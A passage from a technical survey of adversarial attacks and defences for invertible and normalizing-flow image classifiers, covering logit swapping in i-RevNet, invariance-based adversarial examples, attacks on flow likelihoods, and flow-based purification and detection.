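The first two attacks had an L∞ budget of 0.0314. CW needed a much smaller change, with a largest pixel difference of 0.0135 on average. This network satisfied the Lipschitz constraint, but that evidently did not protect it. The remaining accuracy of nearly 8% does not indicate robustness either, because CW has no budget. An image that is still classified correctly after the attack means that the search failed, and better settings would probably have caused the remaining images to be misclassified too.

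These numbers also indicate how loose the worst-case bound is. If one takes the averages at face value, the latent vector moved 14 to 22 times as far as the image, while the bound for the 54-block network with c = 0.9 allows a factor of 10^12.8. Behrmann and colleagues (2021) note that such products of per-layer bounds are usually loose and mainly useful for comparing designs. A certificate that guarantees nothing is therefore not evidence that a network is fragile, but an actual stretching factor of about 20 was enough for the attacks to succeed.

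Bai and colleagues also attacked by changing the class scores directly, adjusting the remainder to keep the latent vector as close as possible to the original, and running the network backwards to obtain an image. A latent change of 0.06 switched the label but changed the image by 9.6, and some results looked nothing like the original. A small latent change can thus produce a large change in the image, even in a network with bounds in both directions. The method was about four times as fast as PGD, and they propose it mainly for speeding up adversarial training.

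Their experiment used neither a likelihood term nor a detector, so it does not test whether training on p(x) would have made the network harder to attack, as the smaller singular values in the Glow-like classifiers might suggest. It also does not test whether the density would have distinguished the altered images from unaltered ones.

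## Invertible classifiers that ignore large changes to the image

An invertible classifier can ignore much of the information that its latent vector preserves. In experiments that began in 2018, researchers turned an image into a picture of something else without changing any of the class scores.

### i-RevNet, an invertible classifier for ImageNet

Many researchers believed that deep networks classify well because they progressively discard whatever does not bear on the label. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a counterexample that loses no information until its last step. Each block takes an input in two parts, x and x̃, and computes

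$$x_{j+1}=S\,\tilde x_j,\qquad \tilde x_{j+1}=x_j+F(\tilde x_j),$$

where F is a stack of three convolutions. This is an additive coupling layer that also swaps the two parts. Subtracting F(x̃_j) undoes it. S replaces the pooling of an ordinary ResNet: where the resolution has to fall, it moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which keeps every value. Only after the last block does the network average over image positions and project the result onto the classes.

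The i-RevNet misclassified 26.7% of images on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet of similar size. An i-RevNet with about seven times as many parameters matched the ResNet's accuracy. Images reconstructed from the last block differed from the originals by about three parts in a million. Jacobsen and colleagues trained the network for classification only, so it does not provide a density.

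Although the network preserved all the information in an image, it responded mainly to a small part of it. An input image has 150,528 values, so the network's Jacobian has 150,528 singular values. For a typical image, the largest 1,000 accounted for 80% of the sum of the squared singular values. On a subset of 100 classes, a simple classifier using the averaged final features began to lose accuracy only when limited to fewer than about 200 directions of those features.

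### Swapping the logits of two images

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, also removed the averaging and the projection. Their fully invertible RevNet combines i-RevNet with components of Glow, and its output is z = (z_s, z_n). The entries in z_s ("semantic") serve directly as the logits, the class scores that softmax converts into probabilities, while those in z_n ("nuisance") do not affect the classification. Fetaya and colleagues later reused this split for a class-conditional Glow. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and 1,000 classes, z_n makes up more than 99% of z. The fully invertible RevNet's ImageNet error was 29.50%, similar to an 18-layer ResNet's 30.43%.

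The split makes it possible to combine two images, say a goose and a dog:

1. Run the goose through the network F and keep its logits, z_s.
2. Run the dog through F and keep its remaining dimensions, z̃_n.
3. Join the two parts and run the network backwards, which gives the image x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

Because F is one-to-one, running x* forwards returns the same two parts that went in, so all 1,000 class probabilities match the goose's. The algebra does not determine what x* looks like, but on both MNIST and ImageNet it looked like the second image. If the logits contained everything that distinguishes a goose from a dog, x* would have looked like a goose, perhaps with the dog's pose and background.

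Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate this with pictures, including a randomly sampled batch in which some have coloured artifacts. They give no success rate and did not ask people to label the results. The pictures are recognizable, which suggests that numerical errors in the inverse were not a serious problem here. Such errors could have occurred because no real image produced the combined latent vector, and Behrmann and colleagues (2021) later found that invertible networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs.

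A toy example shows how a network can keep information without using it. Suppose each training image consists of two features, x₁ and x₂, which are both +1 in one class and both −1 in the other. Let F be the identity, so that the logit z_s is x₁ and the remainder z_n is x₂. The classifier makes no errors on such data. Combining the logit of (−1, −1) with the remainder of (+1, +1) gives (−1, +1), which the classifier confidently assigns to the −1 class. A person who judges by x₂ would choose the +1 class. The network kept x₂ but did not use it, because x₁ alone was enough to minimize the classification loss.

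In the MNIST network, z_n also encoded the label. A separate classifier given only z_n had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%.

The same construction works on the flow classifiers with a linear head or a Gaussian mixture. On CIFAR-10, the label depends on at most nine directions of z, so one can combine those nine coordinates from one image with the other 3,063 from another. If the mixture model were perfect, the 3,063 coordinates would have the same distribution in every class, and the combined image would belong to the first image's class. With an imperfect model, the combined image may look like the second image's class. A likelihood detector could easily miss it, because both parts are typical under the latent Gaussian and only the log-determinant could lower the density.

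### Insensitivity and oversensitivity

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the image changes so much that people would give it a different label, but the classifier's prediction stays the same. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the opposite failure, in which the classifier is too sensitive to irrelevant changes.

Without a limit on the size of the change, one image can be both an invariance-based example and an ordinary misclassification. A picture that looks like a dog but has the logits of a goose is an invariance-based example if one starts from the goose, and an ordinary misclassification if one starts from a similar photograph of a dog. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge this and say the two views differ only in the reference point.

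This complicates the evidence from networks that are not invertible. Jacobsen and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-152 by adjusting the pixels of various images for 3,000 steps until their logits approximately matched those of a chosen image. They conclude that excessive invariance is not limited to invertible networks. But the procedure is also an ordinary attack on the starting images, with all 1,000 logits as the target and no limit on the size of the change, so its success could equally come from oversensitivity.

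*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence for ordinary networks. Its method starts with an image of a goose and moves towards an image of a Scottish terrier. At each step it removes the component of the movement that lies along the gradient of the loss, then makes a small correction to keep the confidence high. A ResNet-50 classified every image along the way as a goose with very high confidence. The final images were almost indistinguishable from the terrier, so they too are ordinary adversarial examples of it. However, confidence also stayed high along the whole straight line from the goose to the final image, which an attack starting at the terrier would not show.

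*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) analyzes a version of Gilmer and colleagues' concentric-spheres task in which the two failures are clearly distinct. The two classes are spheres in 500 dimensions with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier computes a point's length from only 490 of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold between the radii.

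The visible length of a point on the inner sphere never exceeds 1, which is not above the threshold, so moving the point along the sphere cannot change the prediction. But an attacker can add length in the ten ignored coordinates until the point lies on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still assign it to the inner one. On the outer sphere, an attacker can change the prediction while keeping the point on its sphere by shifting length from the visible coordinates to the ignored ones. Testing with only one of these attacks would make one of the two classes look safe.

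For a linear map, sensitivity depends on the largest singular value, while insensitivity depends on the smallest one and on the directions that the map sends to zero. Lowering the largest singular value, as the likelihood term did in the Glow-like classifiers, therefore does not stop a classifier from ignoring large changes to the image. A constant classifier, for example, resists all small attacks but also ignores every large change.

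Bai and colleagues used the split into class scores and a remainder to examine ordinary adversarial examples. They replaced one part at a time with the same part from the original image, then inverted the result. Neither combination looked like a natural image, so they concluded that the attacks must change the remainder as well as the scores. This surprised them because the attacks target only the scores.

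The evidence for this is thin, consisting of a limited number of pictures. A change in the pixels can affect more than the score coordinates, so one would expect both the scores and the remainder to change. The combinations may also look strange because the inverse could turn a tiny latent change into a large change in the image. Bai and colleagues suggest that patterns in the remainder might help detect attacks, but they did not test this.

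### Independence cross-entropy

An invertible network can't destroy information about the label, but it can move it from z_n to z_s. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) encourage this with a second network, the nuisance classifier D, which tries to predict the label from z_n. Their independence cross-entropy loss for an image with label y is

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\Big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid z_s)+\log D_\phi(y\mid z_n)\Big],$$

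averaged over the training data. The first part is the usual classification loss. In the second, the nuisance classifier adjusts its parameters φ to predict the label better, and the invertible network adjusts θ to make it do worse.

The reason for the loss comes from the chain rule for mutual information I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_n)+I(y;z_s\mid z_n).$$

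The data determine the left side, since z contains the same information as x. Reducing the label information in z_n must therefore increase the label information that z_s adds. Ordinary cross-entropy only rewards label information in z_s and does not penalize a second copy in z_n.

Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term for z_n, under independent Gaussians with learned means and variances, to stabilize training and make the two parts more independent. The full model is therefore a hybrid with an added adversarial term.

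In the toy example, the loss rules out z_n = x₂, because the nuisance classifier would predict every label from it. One solution is z_s = x₁ + x₂ and z_n = x₁ − x₂. On the training data, z_n is then always 0, so swapping it changes nothing. If x₁ later disappears, z_s still has the correct sign. But z_s = x₁ with the same z_n also satisfies the loss and passes the swapping test, and this classifier fails if x₁ disappears, because the label information is then in z_n, which the classifier does not use.

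Jacobsen and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. They prove that z_s retains all the label information that remains in the shifted images, provided that z_n contained no label information after training, that the shift adds none to z_n, and that knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative about the label. The second solution violates the assumption about the shift. Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that z_s contains the information, not that the trained classifier uses it correctly.

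On MNIST, the new loss raised the error of a classifier trained on z_n from 0.34% to 27.70%, while the error of the logits stayed practically the same at 0.38%. In the published examples, changing z_n now altered a digit's style but not its identity. However, random guessing would give an error of about 90%. Fano's inequality, a standard bound that relates error to information, implies that z_n still contained at least 1.6 of the label's 3.3 bits, so the theorem's first assumption was far from satisfied.

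Jacobsen and colleagues then tested the loss on two modified versions of MNIST, which they call shiftMNIST. In the first, the position of a single added pixel gives away the class during training, and the pixel is missing at test time. In the second, each class has its own type of background texture during training, and the test images pair textures and digits at random. Every model had an error of at most 0.53% on the unshifted data. On the shifted data the errors were much higher:

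| Model and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper's main reported improvements, about 38 and 28 points, compare the last row with the ResNet. With the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points, so a large part of the improvement came from changing the network. These shifts also aren't attacks in the usual sense, because nobody searched for the change that would hurt a particular model most. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet as well, but they report results for the new loss only on MNIST and these variants.

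### The trade-off with robustness to small changes

Defences against ordinary adversarial examples train a network to keep its prediction the same within some distance of each image. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that this can make the opposite failure worse. They consider only the final decision, and they limit the size of the change because otherwise any natural image that the classifier confuses with another class would count as a successful attack.

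Suppose ε* is the smallest change that turns a given image of a 3 into a 5. A classifier that is robust only up to ε* may still fail on larger changes that leave the digit a 3, such as a slight shift of the whole image. If it is robust beyond ε*, it must also classify that 5 as a 3. A distance measure that placed every image of the same class closer than any image of another class would avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

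To test this on MNIST, researchers took each original image, found the closest training image of another class after small rotations, shifts and similar transformations, and changed the original towards it. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L∞ budget of 0.3, at least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 21 of 100 images. With a budget of 0.4, they did so for 37 of 100 images, and for 88% of the images that one of the researchers had edited by hand.

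The next table gives the share of images whose human label changed where the model agreed with the new label. The column for few pixels covers attacks that change a small number of pixels (26 on average) by any amount. ABS is a generative classifier by Schott and colleagues, and Binary-ABS is its variant for black-and-white inputs.

| Model | Few pixels | L∞, 0.3 | L∞, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
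| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, L∞, 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |

All the robust models, including the generative classifiers, did worse than the undefended one. The samples are small, and the adversarially trained model was not designed to resist the attacks in the first and last columns. But the same pattern appeared when Tramèr and colleagues varied the strength of adversarial training. Models trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often. Even training with a budget of 0.2 made a model more vulnerable to invariance attacks of size 0.3 and above, although it gained little ordinary robustness to changes that large.

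A mathematical guarantee did not help either. Zhang and colleagues had proved that their model keeps at least 87% accuracy on MNIST under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images with changes of that size, the model predicted the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On the 50 images edited by hand, it agreed with the human labels on 12%. The proof is correct, but it assumes that changes of up to 0.4 never alter the true label. A larger certified radius for a flow classifier would have the same problem once it included images of other classes.

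Such models still do well on the normal test set because it contains few images that would reveal this flaw. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, which makes some irrelevant features predictive. For instance, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good indicator of an 8 and remains so after changes of 0.4. Training on randomly rotated and shifted digits made the robust models agree with people more often, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended model.

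Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which researchers had achieved robustness to large changes. For photographs, they give examples instead of measurements. In one ImageNet picture, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise with the same L2 norm was imperceptible.

Their result does not show that adversarial training worsens the failure that logit swapping exposes. They cite Engstrom and colleagues, who found that different-looking images with nearly the same logits are harder to find for robust models. A model's logits can therefore separate images better while the model still wrongly keeps its decision after a change within its perturbation budget. But robust training does leave large blind spots. Balasubramanian and colleagues also found high-confidence paths between unrelated classes in an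 adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Training against both failures at once gives a compromise. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tested it on 100 adversarial examples of each kind. Ordinary adversarial training raised its accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9% but lowered its accuracy on invariance-based examples from 80.0% to 57.9%. When they added 500 invariance-based examples with human labels during training, accuracy was 79.0% under PGD and 71.0% on invariance-based examples.

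The human labels mattered because the generating algorithm often assigned wrong labels. Retraining the standard network on the algorithm's labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. Independence cross-entropy needs no such examples, but Rauter and colleagues point out that its inventors did not report how well it resists small perturbations.

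## Attacks on the likelihood score of a flow

A flow classifier's label does not depend on the density p(x), so any claim that the model can detect adversarial examples holds only if that density is reliable. An attacker can lower the density of a normal image to cause a false alarm, or raise the density of an abnormal image to get it past the detector.

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, attacked the density directly. Their Glow and RealNVP models had no classifier attached. They ran PGD with log p(x) in place of the classification loss, so for a normal image the attack looks for

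$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \log p(x+\delta).$$

They maximized the same quantity for an image of pure noise. They give ε in grey levels out of 255, so their ε = 8 is about 0.031 on a 0-to-1 scale, the budget used in many attacks on classifiers.

### Making normal images look improbable

The table shows Glow's average bits per dimension on test images after the attack, for CIFAR-10 and LSUN bedroom photographs. Higher values mean the model assigns the images lower likelihood.

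| ε (grey levels) | CIFAR-10 | LSUN bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |
| 16 | not reported | 35.8 |
| 32 | not reported | 36.4 |

At ε = 2, a change that nobody would notice, both averages are already worse than the 8 of a uniform distribution.

The figure of two million is unreliable. Pope and colleagues found that Glow's values on CIFAR-10 hardly varied between evaluations at smaller budgets but did vary once ε reached 8, with some as high as 10¹⁶. One of their example images, a frog, went from 1.6 to 150 at ε = 8, so a few extreme images probably dominate the average.

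RealNVP behaved similarly. With ε = 8 and 50 steps, the attack raised its average from 2.9 to 24.9 on CelebA face photographs and from 2.7 to 19.8 on LSUN. Random noise of the same size raised it only to 5.8 and 4.8. The averages under attack were still rising between 20 and 50 steps, so a longer attack would probably have raised them further.

The values are extreme partly because the Gaussian part of the log-density falls with the square of the length of the latent vector z. If the latent Gaussian has unit variance and accounts for most of the increase at ε = 4 on CIFAR-10, then z has a length of about 1,200, compared with 55 for a typical sample, even though the image has moved by an L2 distance of at most 0.87.

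### The most damaging direction in a linear flow

Pope and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for a linear flow. Such a flow turns the latent Gaussian into another Gaussian with some mean μ and covariance matrix K. For an L2 budget of ε, the change that lowers the density most is

$$\delta^*=(K^{-1}-2\eta I)^{-1}K^{-1}(\mu-x),$$

where η is a number chosen so that δ* has length ε, and large enough that 2ηλ ≥ 1 for every eigenvalue λ of K. If K is spherical, meaning that the data vary equally in all directions, the formula reduces to a step of length ε straight away from the mean. For an image at the mean itself, the best attack moves along the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction in which the data vary least. The log-density then falls by ε²/(2λ_min).

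How much a perturbation lowers the log-density depends strongly on its direction. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their correlation is 0.98, since neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. The variance is 0.124 in the direction where both change together and 0.00125 in the direction where they change oppositely. Starting from the mean, brightening both pixels by 0.03 lowers the log-density by 0.007. Brightening one and darkening the other by the same amount lowers it by 0.72, about a hundred times as much.

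This suggests why a detector might catch an attacker who ignores it. Ordinary attacks on a classifier are not designed to avoid fine patterns in which the values of neighbouring pixels diverge, and those patterns sharply lower the density. But an attacker who knows about the detector can favour changes that resemble the natural variation in the data. Whether such changes are enough to alter the label depends on both the classifier and the density, and can be tested only with detection-aware attacks on complete flow classifiers, which later sections describe.

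### Making noise look probable

For the opposite attack, Pope and colleagues started from images of random pixels and ran 100 steps. With ε = 8, one noise image reached 4.2 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model. They describe such values as on a par with those of normal images, although the test average is 3.4. They show only example images and report neither an average over many noise images nor a success rate against a detector.

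A counting argument shows that the attack could hardly have done better. There are 2^(8D) possible images with D values of 256 levels each. Since probabilities sum to one, at most 2^(bD) of them can have a score of b bits per dimension or less. Each of these lies within 8 grey levels of at most 17^D images, or about 2^(4.09D). An attacker can therefore reach a score of b or less from at most 2^((b+4.09)D) starting images, a vanishing fraction of all images when b is below 3.91. So under any model, an attack with this budget cannot bring a typical noise image much below 3.91 bits per dimension if the result must have whole grey levels.

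The attack came close to this limit, but it started from noise. An adversarial example starts from a genuine photograph, so we can infer little from this result about how easily one could evade a detector.

### Adversarial training for the density

In adversarial training, the model learns from attacked images instead of the originals. The linear flow shows what this costs. When K is spherical, retraining on attacked data leaves the mean in place and multiplies the variance by some factor v > 1. The drop in log-density that an attack can cause then shrinks to 1/v of its former size, while the average log-density of clean data in n dimensions falls by

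$$\frac{n}{2}\left(\log v+\frac{1}{v}-1\right).$$

Doubling the variance halves the effect of an attack and costs 0.14 bits per dimension. Quadrupling it costs 0.46.

Pope and colleagues prove that with enough rounds of retraining, the attack's effect falls below any chosen level with high probability. In the proof, each round multiplies the variance by the same factor, which requires the attack to grow with the model's standard deviation. If ε stays fixed and every round attacks the same original data, the second round changes nothing, because the best attack on a spherical Gaussian does not depend on its variance.

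Adversarial training also fails against a universal attack, which adds one fixed change to every image. The most effective change again lies along the direction of least variance. Retraining moves the mean by that change but leaves the covariance as it was, so the attacker can add the same change again with the same effect.

For Glow, Pope and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with a hybrid version, in which half of each training batch is clean and half attacked. (This "hybrid" has nothing to do with classification.) They trained with ε = 8 and ten attack steps, and obtained these averages in bits per dimension:

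| ε at test time | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, hybrid | LSUN, adversarial | LSUN, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 16 | not reported | not reported | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 32 | not reported | not reported | 7.7 | 8.1 |

Ordinary and hybrid adversarial training both prevent the explosion. Ordinary adversarial training worsens the density of clean images by 1.3 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on LSUN, while the hybrid version reduces these losses to 0.2 and 0.5. The 0.2 loss on CIFAR-10 is still nearly three times the improvement from Glow to the Residual Flow, though Pope and colleagues call the hybrid version's loss marginal.

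The hybrid result is less surprising given that averaging the densities of two models is never more than one bit per image worse than using the better of the two, which is 0.0003 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10. An average of the standard and adversarially trained flows would therefore score about 3.4 on clean images and about as well as the adversarially trained flow on attacked ones. Averaging offers no such guarantee in classification, where a model has to give one answer, and Pope and colleagues note that mixing clean and attacked images is known to fail there.

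The hybrid model also remains sensitive to very small attacks. An attack of one grey level raises its average score on CIFAR-10 from 3.6 to 4.7, while the adversarially trained model's average rises only from 4.7 to 4.9. A detector with a threshold between 3.6 and 4.7 could still raise many false alarms under the weakest attack in the table.

More importantly, both training methods make the flow treat attacked images as normal. Under the standard Glow, samples from the adversarially trained Glow even showed about the same drop in density as attacked photographs. The training helps when the danger is a false alarm, as in a medical system that flags unusual scans, but it undermines a detector meant to reject adversarial examples, which needs attacked images to stand out. For the retrained models, Pope and colleagues report only attacks that lower the density, so it is unclear from their results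 whether an attacker could still raise the density of an abnormal image.

### Unfamiliar images with high density

The density can mislead a detector even without an attack. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019), which Pope and colleagues cite, found that Glow often assigns lower likelihood to data like its training set than to unfamiliar data. The result depends on the pair of datasets. For example, the hybrid from Nalisnick and colleagues' other 2019 paper, when trained on SVHN, gave CIFAR-10 photographs clearly lower densities than house numbers.

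A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how unfamiliar data can score higher than typical samples. The squared length of a sample is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78, so almost all samples lie in a thin shell about 55 from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where the log-density is 0.72 bits per dimension above its typical value in the shell, but the region around the origin is so small that practically no sample falls there.

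Unfamiliar data with the same mean and half the standard deviation have a squared length of about 768, and their log-density is higher by 1,152, or 0.54 bits per dimension. Almost all of these points have a higher density than any sample from the model. A detector that rejects only low densities therefore accepts them all, even though none of them resembles a sample.

A typicality test uses two thresholds instead of one. It compares an image's negative log-likelihood with the average H on the training data and accepts the image only if

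$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\tau.$$

Mackowiak and colleagues' detector follows this principle. In the Gaussian example, a τ that rejects 1% of genuine samples corresponds to only 0.05 bits per dimension, so the test easily rejects data with half the spread.

Photographs vary much more than samples from a Gaussian, so τ has to be far larger in practice. The frog that Pope and colleagues attacked scored 1.6 bits per dimension before the attack, 1.8 better than the CIFAR-10 average. The noise image they attacked scored only 0.8 worse than the average after the attack, so a symmetric window that accepts the frog would also accept the noise.

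The upper threshold also gives little protection against an attacker who can both raise and lower an image's density. Because log p(x) is a continuous function of the image, if an attack can move an image from a density below the accepted range to one above it, it must pass through that range, and the attacker can stop there. The typicality test corrects a mistake about natural data and was not built to withstand a search for inputs that pass it.

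### Flows that guard a separate classifier

A flow can also detect attacks on an ordinary classifier. The two share no parameters, so adding the flow doesn't change the classifier's accuracy. In the bachelor thesis *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows*, Gasimov (2026) paired a Glow model with six classifiers on each of four traffic-sign datasets. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 0% and 21%. The flow's density separated attacked from clean images with a ROC-AUC between 80% and 99%.

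The large perturbation budget makes detection easier and may account for much of the flow's performance. A change of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, and random noise of 8 grey levels doubled RealNVP's bits per dimension on faces. On the high-resolution DFG signs, the flow's ROC-AUC for a ResNet-18 was 80%, compared with 88% for two older detectors that measure distances between the classifier's features.

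Gasimov also trained flows on the image together with the classifier's internal features, and concluded that this made detection worse. A plausible explanation is that a successful attack gives the image the features of its new class, which look normal to the flow. But the thesis's APGD results do not support such a general conclusion. With features from the first layer, the joint version did better in 12 of the 24 comparisons, including five of six on each of the DFG and LISA datasets.

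The attacker in these experiments knew the classifier but not the flow. Gasimov gives a detection-aware objective, which adds −λ log p(x + δ) to the loss for a chosen wrong class, but does not run the attack. *AdvFlow* (2020) describes an attack that uses a flow to generate adversarial images without access to the classifier's gradients. The flow is trained on clean data so that the images resemble that data and are harder to detect.

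Other defences try to repair the image before the classifier sees it, which is called purification. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, do this with a continuous normalizing flow. Instead of a stack of layers, such a flow has a velocity field v(x, t), a network that gives the direction and speed in which an image should move at time t. They train it on pairs of an attacked image x₀ and its clean original x₁. At a random time t between 0 and 1, the network sees the blend x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ and learns to predict the difference between the two images by minimizing

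$$\|v(x_t,t)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2.$$

To purify an image, they start at t = 0 and follow the velocity to t = 1 in ten steps. Neither training nor purification computes a density, so the method avoids the problems of p(x) but also lacks the measure of typicality that motivated flow classifiers.

This version needs examples of the attack during training. A second version, trained only on clean images, adds Gaussian noise to the input and then removes it, with fresh noise at every step to make the purifier harder to attack. Collaert and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 in front of a Wide ResNet classifier. The "blind" attacker has full access to the classifier but does not know about the purifier. The adaptive attacker can also use the purifier's gradients. BPDA approximates these gradients, while DiffHammer, a stronger attack, uses the exact gradients of a shortened purifier with five steps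 instead of ten. PGD and both adaptive attacks have an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Blind PGD | Blind CW | Adaptive, BPDA | Adaptive, DiffHammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.04% | 0% | not applicable | not applicable |
| FlowPure trained on PGD | 96.0% | 92.2% | 91.5% | 13.3% | 1.2% |
| FlowPure trained on CW | 96.0% | 87.3% | 94.4% | 23.4% | 1.1% |
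| FlowPure with Gaussian noise | 89.6% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 74.0% | 43.1% |
| DiffPure (diffusion model) | 90.0% | 89.1% | 89.8% | 71.7% | 40.6% |

The purifiers trained on attacks seem almost perfect until the attacker takes them into account, when they become nearly useless. They can fail even against an attacker who ignores the purifier, if the perturbation is of a different type from those used in training. Under an L2 version of APGD, the classifier's accuracy was 16.4% with the purifier trained on L∞ PGD examples and 89.1% with the Gaussian version.

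The Gaussian version's accuracy was 74% under BPDA but 43% under DiffHammer, a stronger attack. The 43% is an average over ten attempts on each image. If a single misclassification in those ten counts as a success for the attacker, accuracy under DiffHammer falls to 21.9%. Random purification causes some of these errors, since accuracy on unattacked images is 74.6% by the same standard. On CIFAR-100, average accuracy under DiffHammer was 16.1%.

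Collaert and colleagues conclude that no purifier they tested meaningfully protects against an attacker with full access, and that adversarial training still works better there. They consider the blind attacker more realistic because most attackers interact little with the systems they target. That may be true of many deployments, but a defence that works only while it is secret gives no assurance once an attacker learns of it.

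They also used the trained flow as a detector, with the squared length of the velocity at t = 0 as the score. An attacked image should have to move far to become clean, so its initial velocity should be large. This score separated PGD examples from clean images almost perfectly on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It did worse on CW examples, whose changes are smaller. A detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself was generally better on those. All the attackers in the detection experiments were blind, so none tried to keep the initial velocity small.

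## Class-conditional Glow on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In *Conditional Generative Models are not Robust*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and Zemel (2019) attacked a version of Glow whose latent distribution depends on the class. This flow supplies both the label and the density, and some of their attacks targeted both. The work appeared at ICLR 2020 as *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, with Will Grathwohl as a fourth author. Generative classifiers looked promising at the time because Schott and colleagues had classified MNIST digits robustly with one variational autoencoder per class. To test whether this success extends to photographs, Fetaya and colleagues first needed a flow that classified photographs reasonably well.

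### Why maximum likelihood neglects the label

A class-conditional model learns from pairs of an image x and a label y. Its average negative log-likelihood is a sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb E[-\log p(x,y)]=\mathbb E[-\log p(x)]+\mathbb E[-\log p(y\mid x)].$$

The second part is much smaller than the first, which is also why accuracy collapsed at λ = 1 in the residual-flow hybrids. At 3.5 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,750 bits to encode, and ignoring its label adds 3.3 bits, or 0.001 bits per dimension. Papers usually report two decimals, so a perfect classifier and a model that guesses at random could have the same published likelihood.

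This explains a puzzling result in earlier work cited by Fetaya and colleagues. Giving a density model the correct label did not improve the likelihood, and sometimes made it worse, even though the label adds useful information.

Confident mistakes reduce log-likelihood much more than ignoring the label does. A model that gives the true class a probability of one in a million loses 20 bits on that image. In a Gaussian mixture the loss can be far larger. If the class means lie √(2D) apart, as in Izmailov and colleagues' FlowGMM, an image that the flow places at the center of the wrong Gaussian loses D nats of log-likelihood, or 1.44 bits per dimension. If this happened to one image in ten, the average score would worsen by 0.14 bits per dimension, over a hundred times the loss from ignoring the labels. A flow trained only on likelihood therefore does better with overlapping classes than with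 well-separated classes that it sometimes confuses.

Fetaya and colleagues suspected that the Gaussians' sensitivity to outliers was causing the classes to overlap. They replaced the Gaussians with Laplace and Cauchy distributions, which penalize outliers less, but saw no significant difference. They also tried a form of label smoothing that assigns an image to its own class's Gaussian with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to another class's Gaussian. This limits the penalty for a mistake but did not noticeably improve the balance between accuracy and density. Adding the loss of a generative adversarial network made the flow very hard to train.

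### Three ways to train the classifier

The main experiments compare three variants of the model, which differ in their latent distribution and training loss. All three use affine coupling layers and 1×1 convolutions, with 48 blocks for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10.

Fetaya and colleagues also doubled the number of input channels by adding channels of random noise, which makes the flow's layers wider. The model then estimates the joint density of the image and the noise. In principle this leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the noise is independent of the image and has a known density. But the model may not capture that perfectly, so the scores are not exactly comparable with those in other papers.

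The base variant has one Gaussian per class and maximizes log p(x | y). The reweighted variant has the same latent distribution but minimizes

$$-\frac{\log p(x\mid y)}{D}-\log p(y\mid x).$$

By Bayes' rule, log p(x | y) equals log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log p(y), and the last term is constant when the classes are balanced. The base variant is thus a hybrid with λ = 1 in Nalisnick and colleagues' objective. The reweighted variant has λ = 1/(D + 1), nearly the same as the 1/D in the earlier hybrids.

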